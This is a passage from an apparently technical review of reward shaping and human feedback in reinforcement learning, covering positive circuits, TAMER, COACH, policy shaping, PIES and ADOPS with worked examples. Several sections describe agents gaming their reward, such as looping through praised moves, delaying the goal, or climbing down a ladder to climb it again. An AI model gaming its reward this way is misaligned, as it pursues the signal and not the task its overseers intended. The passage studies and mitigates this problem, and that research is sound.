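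A perfect approver, however, never gives praise, because the best action in every state scores zero and all others score below zero. Suppose that entering the house gives a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9. The tile next to the door is then worth 1 and the tile before it 0.9. Stepping from the earlier tile to the one next to the door scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and stepping back scores 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19. Since no score is positive, no loop can produce a net gain. The dog trainers ranked many of the moves correctly, but their scores were too high, so they praised moves that a perfect approver would have scored zero.

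### What a generous trainer adds

The effect of that shift can be worked out by letting the trainer give A\* + c at every step, where c is a constant bonus. Consider a learner one step from a goal that is worth 1 and ends the episode. Going in now returns 1 + βc. If the learner waits one step first, the wait has an advantage of γ − 1, because it only delays the goal. Waiting and then going in returns

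β(c − (1 − γ)) + γ(1 + βc)

This is larger than 1 + βc when

c > (1 + β)(1 − γ)/(βγ)

After waiting once, the learner faces the same choice again, so if waiting is the better choice the first time, it always is. With β = 1, the limits are as follows.

| Discount factor γ | Smallest bonus per step at which delay starts to pay |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 |
| 0.999 | 0.0020 |

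Saying "good dog" for each correct step, with praise worth c = 0.5, is safe at γ = 0.5, but at γ = 0.99 it can make delay more rewarding than finishing the task. Lowering the approval weight β prevents this only if β falls to about 0.02 or less. In a task that never ends, such as the thermostat's, c does no harm.

### Positive circuits

Knox and Stone (2015), in *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward*, call this the "positive circuits" problem and give evidence that real trainers are generous enough to cause it. They reexamined records of 46 people who had trained programs to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Over a whole session, 45 of them gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose programs couldn't clear ten lines a game gave mostly praise. A circuit that averages a reward of 0.5 per step is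 worth about 50 at γ = 0.99, which may be more than any route to the goal is worth.

In the hill-climbing car task, Knox and Stone modeled how each of 19 trainers responded and let a program learn from each model's predictions as if they were rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. The programs collected more predicted approval as they got worse at the task. The trainers had taught a program that considered only immediate approval, so they might have responded differently to one that planned ahead.

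A second experiment, in which people trained a robot live, removed that objection. The robot moved through a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves, and used one of five discount factors from 0 to 1. Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. Feedback from 35 of the 42 trainers contained at least one positive circuit, as did feedback from half the trainers who had given mostly punishment.

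Trainers of the most far-sighted robots gave more punishment than praise, and one trainer of a robot with γ = 0.9 reported that only the punishment key worked. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that dog trainers didn't adapt. Ho and colleagues looked at praise for correct steps, while Knox and Stone compared all praise with all punishment, and a robot that behaves badly will get more punishment even from a trainer who hasn't changed strategy.

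Short-sighted learning helps because a robot with γ = 0 ignores future approval and picks the move with the highest predicted approval at that moment. It therefore has no extra reason to repeat a loop, and a constant bonus raises every move in a state equally. The drawback is that the trainer has to teach every step, and the robot can learn which moves people like without learning where they want it to go. The MONA experiments later used short-sighted training as a safety method.

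### Taking away the end of the episode

Knox and Stone then kept the same maze but returned the robot to the start whenever it reached the goal, so reaching the goal no longer stopped it from collecting approval. Success was now about equally high at every discount factor below 1, and the robots with γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success.

The same change would make the correct route best for the dog in the garden. If the dog reappears at the start after entering the house, the correct route earns three praises and one treat in four moves, an average of 0.625 a move. The best loop through the garden averages 0.25, and stepping back and forth in front of a state trainer averages 0.5. But this result depends on the reward values. Removing the end of the episode cancels the effect of a constant bonus, but a trainer who praised one part of the path much more than the rest could still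 make a loop there better than the full route.

The far-sighted robots had also learned something about the goal itself. Knox and Stone took the robots that had learned the route and started each from ten different squares off the best path. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 reached the goal from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the usual route, 9 of those 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values.

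These robots recalculated the value of every square many times between moves, which is impossible in a large task. When the program mostly updated squares near the robot, the robot took a median of 250 moves to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 under full updating, even though the task had no end. Squares the program had not yet considered kept a value of zero, while familiar ones had higher values because people had praised the robot there. The trained policy could therefore be poor even if the optimal policy was fine.

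Poor optimisation can also hide a bad objective. In one version of the maze, reaching either the goal or a pit ended the episode. The program with local updates reached the goal more reliably than the one with full updates, and Knox and Stone suspect this was because it was worse at finding positive circuits. The pit also rules out giving only punishment as a remedy, since a robot that loses reward at every step may do best by jumping into the nearest pit.

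### When a preference model learns the advantage

Preference models can acquire the same unwanted constant even when no trainer is generous with praise. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) consider people who compare two short clips of behaviour. The usual method assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues think people are more likely to judge how far each clip departs from the best behaviour. This quantity, called *regret*, is the sum of the advantages with the sign reversed.

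In one example, each step gives a reward of −1 and two clips each last two steps, so both have a total reward of −2. One clip follows the best route and has a regret of 0, while the other has a regret of 4. A model based on total reward predicts that people will split evenly between the clips. A model based on regret predicts that about 98% of people will choose the clip that follows the best route, which seems much closer to what people would do.

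If people do judge by regret, a model trained to find the reward learns the advantage instead. Knox and colleagues prove that this mistake is harmless when the learned advantage is exact. If the best score in every state is 0, so is the best possible return, and the learner achieves it by always taking an action that scores 0, whatever the discount factor.

The learned scores are only estimates, however, and they can be off by a constant that comparing clips of equal length won't expose. Adding c to the score of every step raises both totals by the same amount, so the predicted preferences stay the same. A positive c can reward the learner for going in loops, and a negative one can make it rush to any available ending. Knox and colleagues find that errors do harm only when the best learned score in some state differs from 0, and that the damage depends on how much score a loop can accumulate.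 They recommend using the scores as advantages, which means taking the highest-scoring action in each state without adding up scores across steps. They also argue that developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT in effect already did this, because they trained each reply as a separate choice, with γ equal to 0.

### Praise that depends on what the trainer expects

So far the advantage has compared an action with the best one available, but trainers may instead compare it with what the learner usually does. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) told people that a virtual dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at walking to a goal without crossing certain cells. The dog behaved as described for two rounds. In the third round every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the cells but wasn't the shortest.

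On a scale from −50 to 50, the first step of that route received an average of +9.8 from people with a "bad" dog, −18.3 from people with an "alright" dog and −10.8 from people with a "good" one. People praised or punished the same move depending on what the dog had done before. MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback as an advantage relative to the current policy π, or Q^π − V^π. The model fits imperfectly, because an "alright" dog that does what it always does has an advantage of zero, yet people punished it, as they would if they were comparing it with the best route.

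If π stays fixed, this kind of approval is as harmless as the perfect kind. The derivation above still holds with V^π in place of V\*, so the approval is again the task reward plus a potential-based shaping term, even though some of its scores are positive. If the trainer's expectations change during training, the potential changes too, and its terms may no longer cancel. A learner that maximised total praise might then gain more by behaving badly until people expected little, and then improving. The dogs in this experiment followed a script, so they could not do this.

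MacGlashan and colleagues avoid the problem by never adding responses up as reward. Their algorithm, COACH, makes the action just taken more likely after praise and less likely after punishment, in proportion to the response. They proved that if people report the advantage relative to the current policy, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. They also used it to teach five behaviours to a wheeled robot. Shah, Halpern and colleagues later found, in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), that COACH can behave sub-optimally even with advantage feedback. They proved that a modified version, episodic COACH, converges whether people's responses express rewards, advantages or which action is right.

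## Human feedback and task reward combined in mountain car

COACH never counts praise as reward, and neither did an earlier program called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) had people watch TAMER and press one key to approve of what it had just done and another to disapprove. From these responses, TAMER built a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts how much the trainer will approve of action a in state s. It then took the action with the highest predicted approval.

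TAMER ignores future approval, like the maze robots with a discount factor of 0. It also learns nothing from silence, because a silent trainer may have stopped paying attention. In a task with a new move every 150 milliseconds, it spreads each response over the moves made 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, to allow for the trainer's reaction time.

Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, and by the third game it was clearing an average of 66 lines. Other published programs, which learned from the game score alone, cleared five lines or fewer by then. After thousands of games, though, the best of those programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game. Most of TAMER's trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could teach it to play any better. Its policy then stayed the same because it did not learn from the score.

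Knox and Stone also tested TAMER on mountain car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car between two hills must rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to reach the top of one. The task reward is −1 per time step. They compared TAMER with SARSA(λ), a version of the algorithm used for the bicycle that also passes each correction back to recent actions. Programs trained by 19 people outperformed a well-tuned SARSA(λ) for the first five episodes and were about level with it afterwards.

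### Eight ways to use the same model

In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) tried to get both fast early learning and higher final performance. They gave a finished model Ĥ to a SARSA(λ) learner that also received the task reward, and compared eight ways of using the model.

Two of these ways change the reward:

- *Reward shaping* adds βĤ(s, a) to the task reward. With a fixed β this can change the optimal policy, as the choice between A and B showed. Knox and Stone therefore faded β, so that the task reward alone sets the objective in the end.
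- The *potential* method sets Φ(s) to the highest approval that Ĥ predicts for any action in state s, and adds the change in Φ to the reward. This preserves the task optimum if there is no discounting. With discounting, the formula as printed lacks the factor γ that the theorem requires.

Another four change how the learner represents or estimates the value of actions. None of them changes what the learner is trying to maximise:

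- The *extra feature* method gives the learner Ĥ(s, a) as one more input for estimating values. The optimum survives, but the learner may estimate values badly.
- The *starting values* method trains the learner's initial estimates to match a multiple of Ĥ. Later experience can overwrite them, so the optimum survives.
- *Q augmentation* adds βĤ to the estimate Q wherever the learner uses it, both in choosing actions and in updating Q. The optimum survives if the learner can correct each estimate separately.
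- The *extra action* method adds an option meaning "do what TAMER would do". This option only duplicates an action the learner already has, so the best possible return stays the same.

The last two methods change only how the agent chooses actions. *Action biasing* picks the action with the highest Q + βĤ, but updates Q from the task reward alone. *Control sharing* lets Ĥ pick the action with some probability and otherwise lets the learner choose. If Ĥ's influence never fades, either method could keep the agent on a worse action, but the learner's objective still has the same optimal policy as the task. Once the influence fades, the learner can act on its own estimates.

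In principle, Q augmentation does not need fading. Because Ĥ is fixed, Q + βĤ behaves like an ordinary SARSA estimate that started βĤ higher, much as in Wiewiora's equivalence, and experience corrects it as usual. In mountain car, however, the learner builds its estimates from a limited set of overlapping curves, so it may be unable to cancel Ĥ exactly.

A choice between two actions shows the differences. Action A has a task return of 10 and no approval, while action B has a task return of 8 and an approval of 3. Suppose β = 1 and the learner has tried both actions often enough for its estimates to settle.

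| Method | Learned values of A and B | Choice at β = 1 | Choice if β suddenly drops to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | 10 and 11 | B | B, until it relearns |
| Q augmentation | 10 and 5 | A | A |
| Action biasing | 10 and 8 | B | A |
| Control sharing | 10 and 8 | B | A |

Only action biasing and control sharing leave the learner with the true task returns. After reward shaping, the estimate for B is 3 too high, and the learner has to try B several more times before it switches to A. Q augmentation chooses correctly throughout this example. But if the trainer had given the 3 points to A instead, the learned values would be 7 for A and 8 for B, and suddenly removing Ĥ would make the learner wrongly switch from A to B. Knox and Stone never gradually reduced Ĥ's influence in Q augmentation.

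### How fading works

For reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing, Knox and Stone multiplied the weight by 0.98 at the end of every episode, which halves it about every 34 episodes. The weight is 13% of its starting value after 100 episodes and about 0.004% after 500.

How long approval can distort the optimum depends on the initial weight. In the example with A and B, a β that starts at 1 falls below the threshold of 2/3 after 21 episodes. If it starts at 100, this takes 249 episodes, about half of a 500-episode run.

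Fading by episode can also fail when an agent can avoid finishing the task. While a reward-shaped learner stays in a loop of praised moves, the episode doesn't end, so the weight doesn't fall. A time limit or fading per time step would fix this, and random exploration might too, if it eventually takes the car up the hill.

Choosing how fast to fade the human feedback is still partly guesswork. Bahrpeyma lists the relationship between a signal's rate of change and the learner's stability as unresolved. PIES, a later method for using advice, also relies on fading.

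### What happened on the hill

Knox and Stone took two models from the 19 people who had trained TAMER on mountain car, one that performed near the middle of the group and one that performed best. They ran each combination at least 30 times for 500 episodes. For each method with an adjustable strength, they tried four to six settings and reported the one that collected the most reward, which biases the results in favor of those methods.

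Action biasing collected the most task reward over the whole run with both models, followed by control sharing. Only these two methods collected more than the best trainer's TAMER model did alone. Reward shaping and Q augmentation also beat SARSA(λ). Starting values gave a small, inconsistent improvement. The extra action improved results with the best trainer's model but worsened them with the typical one, and the extra feature worsened them with both.

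The potential had the least effect. Knox and Stone suggest that trainers' feedback compares actions within a state and contains little information about which states are good. A perfect approver's highest score in every state is 0, so Φ would be 0 everywhere and this method would add no bonus.

To test whether approval only helped the learner reach the same policy sooner, Knox and Stone ran SARSA(λ) for 1,000 episodes without it. With its better settings, SARSA(λ) averaged a reward of −98.8 per episode over the last 100 episodes, and almost all the methods that had outperformed it after 500 episodes still did. The task optimum was the same with or without approval, but the learner ended up with a better policy after temporary guidance than after twice as many episodes alone.

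### Cart pole, and a ranking of four methods

In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) retested reward shaping, Q augmentation, action biasing and control sharing on mountain car and added a second task, cart pole, in which a cart must move to keep an attached pole upright. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up. One of the researchers trained the approval model, Ĥ, for cart pole. They wrote that for all four methods, the task reward alone defines optimal behaviour, while Ĥ "provides guidance but not an objective".

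A method passed the test if it beat both SARSA(λ) and TAMER, over the whole run and at the end of it. Action biasing and control sharing passed in both tasks and were the least sensitive to the choice of β. Q augmentation passed in cart pole but did significantly worse than those two. Reward shaping was the weakest, and in cart pole even its best setting did not significantly change SARSA(λ)'s performance.

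Knox and Stone concluded that the more directly approval affects the choice of action, the more it helps, and the more it affects the updates to Q, the less it helps. They point out that researchers usually justify reward shaping as a way to guide exploration, but it guides exploration only indirectly, by first changing the values the learner is trying to estimate.

This ranking does not prove that reward shaping changed the optimal policy, since the shaping weight faded in these experiments. In cart pole, slow or confused learning is a likelier explanation, because generous praise for every step would encourage the agent to keep the pole up, which the task reward already does.

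In the 2012 paper, a trainer could also give feedback while the learner was already practising. Fading Ĥ's influence by episode would be too crude in this case, because the trainer may have just corrected one part of the task and never commented on another. The program instead tracked how recently the trainer had given feedback in similar situations. It raised Ĥ's influence there and let it decay when training stopped. Action biasing and control sharing both did better than SARSA(λ), but three runs per condition were too few for statistical significance.

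### What the learner has to do for itself

Leaving the reward unchanged keeps the optimal policy the same, but it doesn't ensure that the learner finds that policy. If the estimates for A and B both start at 0 and Ĥ picks B every time, a learner that doesn't explore will keep choosing B after the guidance ends. If it picks at random a tenth of the time, it tries A about once in every 20 choices and can learn that A is better.

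Higher starting values would also make the learner try A. If both estimates start at 20, choosing B lowers its estimate towards 8, and A soon looks better. But high starting values can also work against good advice, as Knox and Stone found in mountain car, where a starting value of 0 is optimistic because every step gives a reward of −1. The actions that Ĥ recommended looked worse the more the learner tried them, while untried actions kept their high values. Almost every method did better with a pessimistic start of about −120, which let the learner benefit most from approval but gave it less reason to test the alternatives.

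The learner must also be able to correct what it learned under guidance. SARSA estimates the value of the policy it is following, so its early estimates include the effects of later actions that Ĥ selects, and they must change as the guidance fades. Standard convergence proofs cover this if the learner keeps a separate estimate for each action in each state, keeps trying them all, and gradually stops exploring at random. Those proofs don't cover the overlapping curves used in mountain car, or neural networks.

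### Feedback as evidence

A weight on approval is also awkward to choose, because a press of a key has no natural value in points. In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, proposed treating "right" and "wrong" as evidence about which action is best. Their algorithm, Advise, needs an estimate C of how often a label is correct. If an action has Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is a good action is

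C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, one more "right" label than "wrong" gives 80%, and two more give 94%. With C = 0.5, the result is always 50% because the labels are no better than coin tosses.

The learner estimates from the task reward how likely each action is to be best. Advise multiplies these probabilities by the ones estimated from the trainer's labels, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose experience gives A a 90% chance of being best and B 10%, while a trainer has given B two net "right" labels and A none. Assuming only one action is best, the labels favour B by 16 to 1, and B ends up with 64%. If more experience raises A to 99.9%, the same labels leave B with less than 2%. The trainer's influence shrinks without a schedule for reducing it, as long as the evidence from the task grows faster than the evidence from the labels.

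Griffith and colleagues argue that with enough time, any rate of feedback above zero and any C other than 0.5 provide enough information to pick the optimal action with probability 1. Their model assumes that the trainer knows the right answer, that errors are independent, and that the program has a usable estimate of C. A trainer who sincerely prefers B violates this model. Twenty net labels for B at C = 0.8 give odds of about a trillion to one, which the program would treat as overwhelming evidence even though the labels all repeat the same mistake.

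The experiments used a simulated trainer and varied how often it gave feedback and how often that feedback was correct. In small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, Advise did best when feedback was constant and always correct. When correct feedback came only 10% of the time in Pac-Man, Advise did about as well as learning without a trainer, and control sharing did far worse. Action biasing beat Advise in Pac-Man when the trainer responded half the time and was right 80% of the time. Griffith and colleagues had tuned the rival methods for perfect feedback and kept those settings, which gave Advise some advantage.

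In a shorter account of the same work, Griffith and colleagues report that reward shaping with imperfect feedback could send the agent into infinite loops in Frogger, a problem also seen with the bicycle. They had to use a small value for each label to avoid this. In Pac-Man, the ghost could chase the agent out of such loops.

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) replaced the simulated trainer with 26 people, who judged recorded Pac-Man moves. Learners using their feedback averaged 462 points on one board and 413 on another over 1,000 games, compared with 444 and 372 with a simulated trainer's feedback on the same moves and 426 and 354 without feedback. The simulated trainer had only one winning strategy and marked moves from others as wrong, but the people often accepted those moves. Q-learning, the underlying algorithm, found an optimal policy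 on these boards in every case, so the feedback affected only how many points the learner collected while learning.

An anonymous reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the 2013 paper, objected that counting labels still turns them into values. Cederborg and colleagues' version supports this objection. Their learner picks actions with probability proportional to e^(Q/1.5), so multiplying by a probability P is the same as adding 1.5 ln P to Q, which is action biasing with a particular scale. Praise can at most double an action's odds against an unlabelled one, equivalent to adding about 1 point to Q in a game where winning earns a reward of 500. Criticism has no such limit. At their setting of C = 0.7, ten net "wrong" labels subtract about 12 points.

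### The same choice in deep learning

Neural networks have made these methods usable in larger tasks. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz trained a network to predict whether each action is right and combined it with standard deep learning algorithms. In simulation, the combined method matched or beat the alternatives on average.

*Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) complicates the case for preserving the optimal policy. Lee and colleagues tested 29 simulated robot tasks, each with a task reward and a heuristic reward that experts wrote to encourage sensible movement. Training on the heuristic reward alone did slightly better than training on the sum of the two. Potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward alone, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the invariance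 guarantee "rarely holds in practice".

The results support a narrower conclusion, because the experiment measured trained policies and the theorem is about optimal ones. The experiment also used the heuristic reward for each step as the potential, whereas a good potential estimates the long-term value of a state. Still, keeping the optimal policy unchanged is of little use to a designer if the robot never learns a policy close to it.

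Lee and colleagues' method, HEPO, trains one policy on the heuristic reward alone and another on the sum of the heuristic and task rewards. It raises the weight on the task reward whenever the combined policy does worse at the task than the heuristic-only policy. Twelve graduate students wrote heuristics for a robot arm that opens a cabinet, and two of them accidentally rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. On a scale where the experts' heuristic scores 1, training on the students' heuristics alone scored 0.44 and HEPO scored 0.94.

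Lee and colleagues acknowledge that HEPO doesn't guarantee the optimal policy for the task. In the choice between A and B, the heuristic policy picks B and has a task return of 8. The combined policy may then also pick B, because B matches the heuristic policy's task return and has the higher total, 11.

Directly changing an agent's value estimates can fail, just as it did in simpler programs. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers raised the estimated value of climbing while an agent in the video game Kangaroo was on a ladder. They expected the agent to learn faster, but it began to climb down so that it could climb up again.

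Other designs limit advice to the start of training. *Teaching RL Agents to Act Better* (2025) uses a model that interprets images and text to suggest actions, and trains the policy to imitate them only during an initial period. It skips the imitation when the agent's own value estimates already favour the suggested action.

In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) trained a network on directional feedback such as "more to the left". The network adjusted the learner's actions in every second training episode and stopped after a set number of episodes. The reward was the task reward throughout. In simulated billiards, 500 to 1,000 directional labels cut the training needed by about a third. When right-or-wrong labels were used in the same way to guide exploration, five times as many were needed for the same gain. A simulated trainer supplied all the billiards labels, but in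 a separate test the researchers themselves gave 500 labels in under 40 minutes, enough to train a walking robot to navigate.

Schiavi and colleagues also used such a network after training, and this time left it on. A simulated robot that had passed obstacles on the left and right equally often now passed them on the trainer's preferred side 96% of the time, and still reached its goal about as often. In an unfamiliar building, where the network could turn the robot in any direction, the robot's success rate fell from 68% to 61% and its collision rate rose from 4% to 21%.

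## A method for making any advice harmless, and the error found in it

Advice such as "more to the left" is about actions, and so is most praise. Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem assigns potentials to states, so anyone who wants its guarantee must first convert the advice into potentials. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) shows how this conversion can lose the advice. For example, a trainer might want to encourage the same action in two states and give it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from the first state to the second, where the agent repeats it, the bonus without discounting is 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent gets no encouragement for a move the trainer wanted.

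Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed letting people state advice as an ordinary reward, such as +1 for every move right or down, and having a program work out the potentials.

### Potentials for actions

Their method needs potentials that depend on the action as well as the state. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan had introduced these in 2003. If the agent takes action a in state s, and then a′ in s′, the bonus is

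F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

The terms cancel along the agent's path as they do for ordinary potentials, leaving

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a)

An ordinary potential lowers the learned value of every action in a state by the same amount. Here the potential depends on the action, so each value falls by that action's own potential, which can change the ranking. In the choice between A and B, a potential of 3 on A lowers its learned value to 7, below B's 8, the same values as under Q augmentation. Wiewiora and colleagues correct this by adding Φ(s, a) back whenever the agent chooses an action. Without this correction, an agent that maximises its reward is not guaranteed to keep the original optimal policy.

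### Learning the potential from the advice

Let H(s, a) be the advice. The bonus should equal H, so Φ must satisfy

Φ(s, a) = −H(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

This is the equation for an action value with −H as the reward, so a program can learn Φ in the same way that Sarsa learns Q:

1. Set Φ to zero for every state and action.
2. After each move, shift Φ(s, a) a little towards −H(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′).
3. Add γ times the new Φ(s′, a′), minus the old Φ(s, a), to the task reward.
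4. Update Q from this sum, using a learning rate that becomes much smaller than the one for Φ.

For example, if an agent receives advice of +1 at every step forever and γ = 0.9, Φ settles at −10. The bonus is then 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, equal to the advice. When the next state or action is random, individual bonuses vary, but their expected value is still H.

Because Φ changes during training, the agent must also add back the right version when it chooses an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues concluded that the right version was the initial one, Φ₀. Since Φ₀ is zero everywhere, the agent could skip the correction and pick the action with the highest Q.

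They first tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner and advice of +1 for moving right or down. An agent given the advice directly as reward got worse with training, because it found a loop of rewarded moves, as the bicycle had. An agent given the converted advice learned much faster than one without advice. In cart pole, the advice rewarded pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. With the discount factor tuned for each method, the agent with converted advice kept the pole up for an average of 9,982 steps out of 10,000 near the end of training, compared with 5,115 for the agent without advice.

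The advice in both tasks was good, and the bonus takes time to match it. If the agent in the grid keeps pushing against the right-hand wall, the first push earns a bonus of −0.099 at the experiment's settings (γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1 for Φ). The bonus stays negative for 95 pushes before it starts to approach +1. This delay may explain why the agent didn't get stuck in a loop during the 100 training episodes.

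### The wrong version of the potential

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues found the error and reported it in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020). Anna Harutyunyan, the lead author of the 2015 paper, was a co-author. A journal version followed in 2022.

The 2015 proof adds up the bonuses from the start of training, which leaves −Φ₀ for the agent's first action. But an agent choosing at a later time t can only affect rewards from t onwards. Adding up the bonuses from t leaves −Φₜ(s, a), which contains everything the program has learned from the advice so far. The agent must therefore add back the current potential, even if the potential started at zero.

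The choice between A and B shows the difference. This time the adviser gives 3 points to B, and the episode ends after one action.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Task return | 10 | 8 |
| Potential learned from the advice | 0 | −3 |
| Bonus | 0 | 3 |
| Learned value | 10 | 11 |
| After adding the initial potential (2015) | 10 | 11 |
| After adding the current potential (2020) | 10 | 8 |

Under the 2015 rule, the agent picks B, just as it would if the designer had added the advice to the reward directly.

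Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the failure in a two-by-two grid. Reaching the goal gives a task reward of 1, γ is 0.3, and a bad adviser gives 1 for moves away from the goal. An agent next to the goal gets 1 by entering it. If it instead steps away and back forever, and the bonus equals the advice, it gets 1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + … ≈ 1.10, so the policy that maximizes task reward plus bonus never enters the goal. In 50 runs, agents using the 2015 method did not converge to the task-optimal policy, and raising the initial exploration rate from 10% to 30% or 50% didn't help. Agents that added back the current potential did converge to it.

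In the same grid, when the adviser gave good advice by rewarding moves towards the goal, an agent with this correction learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues explain that the potential the agent adds back is more negative than the earlier potentials that produced its bonuses, so the correction removes more than the advice has contributed.

Suppose the adviser gives the 3 points to A, and both Q and Φ move halfway to their targets on each trial. The first trial of A raises Q from 0 to 5 and lowers Φ to −1.5, but the bonus is 0 because the old potential was 0. The agent therefore rates A at 3.5, instead of the 5 it would have given without advice. It rates A at 6 instead of 7.5 after the second trial, and at about 7.6 instead of 8.75 after the third. The agent underrates the recommended action until both estimates settle.

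### Advice in a separate estimate

Behboudian and colleagues' replacement is PIES, short for *policy invariant explicit shaping*. It learns Q from the task reward alone and keeps Φ, learned from the advice as before, in a separate estimate. The agent picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

Since Φ is learned from −H, subtracting it favours actions that lead to more advice reward. This resembles Knox and Stone's action biasing, except that −Φ estimates the total advice reward to come, while their model predicts only immediate approval. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each episode until it reaches 0.

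Once ξ is 0, the agent acts on task values that the advice never changed. PIES therefore preserves the task's optimal policy in the limit, though the agent must still explore enough to learn those values. In the tests, PIES found the optimal policy despite the bad adviser. With good advice, it learned faster than Sarsa alone in the small grid, the 20 × 20 grid and cart pole.

But the fading speed had to suit the advice. In the small grid, the researchers tried several speeds and kept the best for each kind of advice, fading bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't match the speed to it this way. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a fixed schedule can waste training on bad advice and sometimes give good advice too little time.

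### Paying a bonus and taking it back

Later work tried to keep the bonus in the reward without changing the optimal policy. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) addresses bonuses that a program generates for itself, usually for exploring unfamiliar states. These can distract an agent much as praise can. In other researchers' earlier experiment, an agent stayed in front of a screen of random images because it could never predict the next one.

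Their first method, PBIM, adds each bonus as usual, then subtracts them all on the last step of the episode, adjusted for discounting. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first of ten steps requires subtracting 1/0.99⁹ ≈ 1.095 on the last. The discounted total of the bonuses and the subtraction is then zero whatever the agent does. A more general version, GRM, can subtract each bonus sooner, such as ten steps after it is given.

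The guarantee requires episodes that end and bonuses that don't depend on the agent's later actions. Future bonuses then cancel out completely, and the agent's next action can't change the amount still to be deducted for earlier bonuses.

Forbes and colleagues tested the methods on DoorKey-8×8, a key-and-door puzzle, with a bonus for visiting squares the agent had seldom visited in that episode. At the setting where the bonus most distorted the optimal policy, an agent without a bonus never learned the puzzle. An agent trained with the ordinary bonus took an average of 62 steps, because it could collect more bonus by finishing later. Taking back the bonus at the end of the episode cut the average to 51 steps, and taking back each bonus after ten steps cut it to 38. The end-of-episode method worked only when the program also subtracted the average bonus at each step.

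Forbes and colleagues argue that subtracting the bonus late helps because the agent is slow to learn that the bonus is worthless. Until then, it pursues the bonus and explores. An agent that learned this at once would ignore the bonus and get no guidance from it.

### Changing only the bonuses that mislead

PBIM failed completely on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which players score so rarely that most programs need an exploration bonus to score at all. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that episodes could last 4,500 steps. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 at the start of such an episode requires a deduction of about 4 × 10¹⁹ at the end. The agents quickly learned to stand still and never scored. GRM worked best when it subtracted each bonus on the next step, but it still scored lower than the unmodified bonus.

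They also tried a variant of PIES that faded the exploration bonus itself, whereas the original fades a separate estimate of long-term advice. The bonus's weight reached zero halfway through training. Scores were good at first, but fell quickly as the weight approached zero and never recovered. The agents had evidently not learned enough to do without the bonus.

Their own method, ADOPS, changes a bonus only when the bonus would reverse a preference based on the task reward. The learner estimates the values of the task reward and the bonus separately. If an action's estimated task value is lower than the current policy's, ADOPS lowers the bonus as needed to keep the action's combined value below the policy's. If the action's estimated task value is at least as high, ADOPS raises the bonus as needed to keep its combined value at least equal to the policy's.

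Suppose B again has a bonus of 3, and the agent currently picks A. ADOPS cuts B's bonus to just under 2, so that B scores just under 10 and A stays ahead. If the agent currently picks B, which scores 8 + 3 = 11, ADOPS gives A a bonus of 1, so that A also scores 11 and the agent gains no reward by switching to A. To rule out B, the proof assumes that training settles only on "stable" policies. Picking B is unstable because A ties with B while the agent picks B, and beats it once the agent picks A.

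The theorem also assumes accurate value estimates, but it doesn't require episodes to end or bonuses to be independent of later actions. With accurate estimates and a stable policy, the optimal policy for the task remains optimal even if the agent receives bonuses forever. But its margin over other policies can be extremely small. In the experiments, ADOPS lowered misleading bonuses by only a ten-millionth more than needed for a tie. A learner with noisy scores could hardly detect such a gap, so in the example it might keep picking B for a very long time.

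Estimates are also poor early in training, so a variant called ADOPES starts with the unmodified bonus and phases in the correction. Over 20 runs, ADOPES scored significantly higher on Montezuma's Revenge than the unmodified bonus, and every version of ADOPS that the researchers tested outperformed PBIM, GRM and PIES.

### A potential learned from pictures

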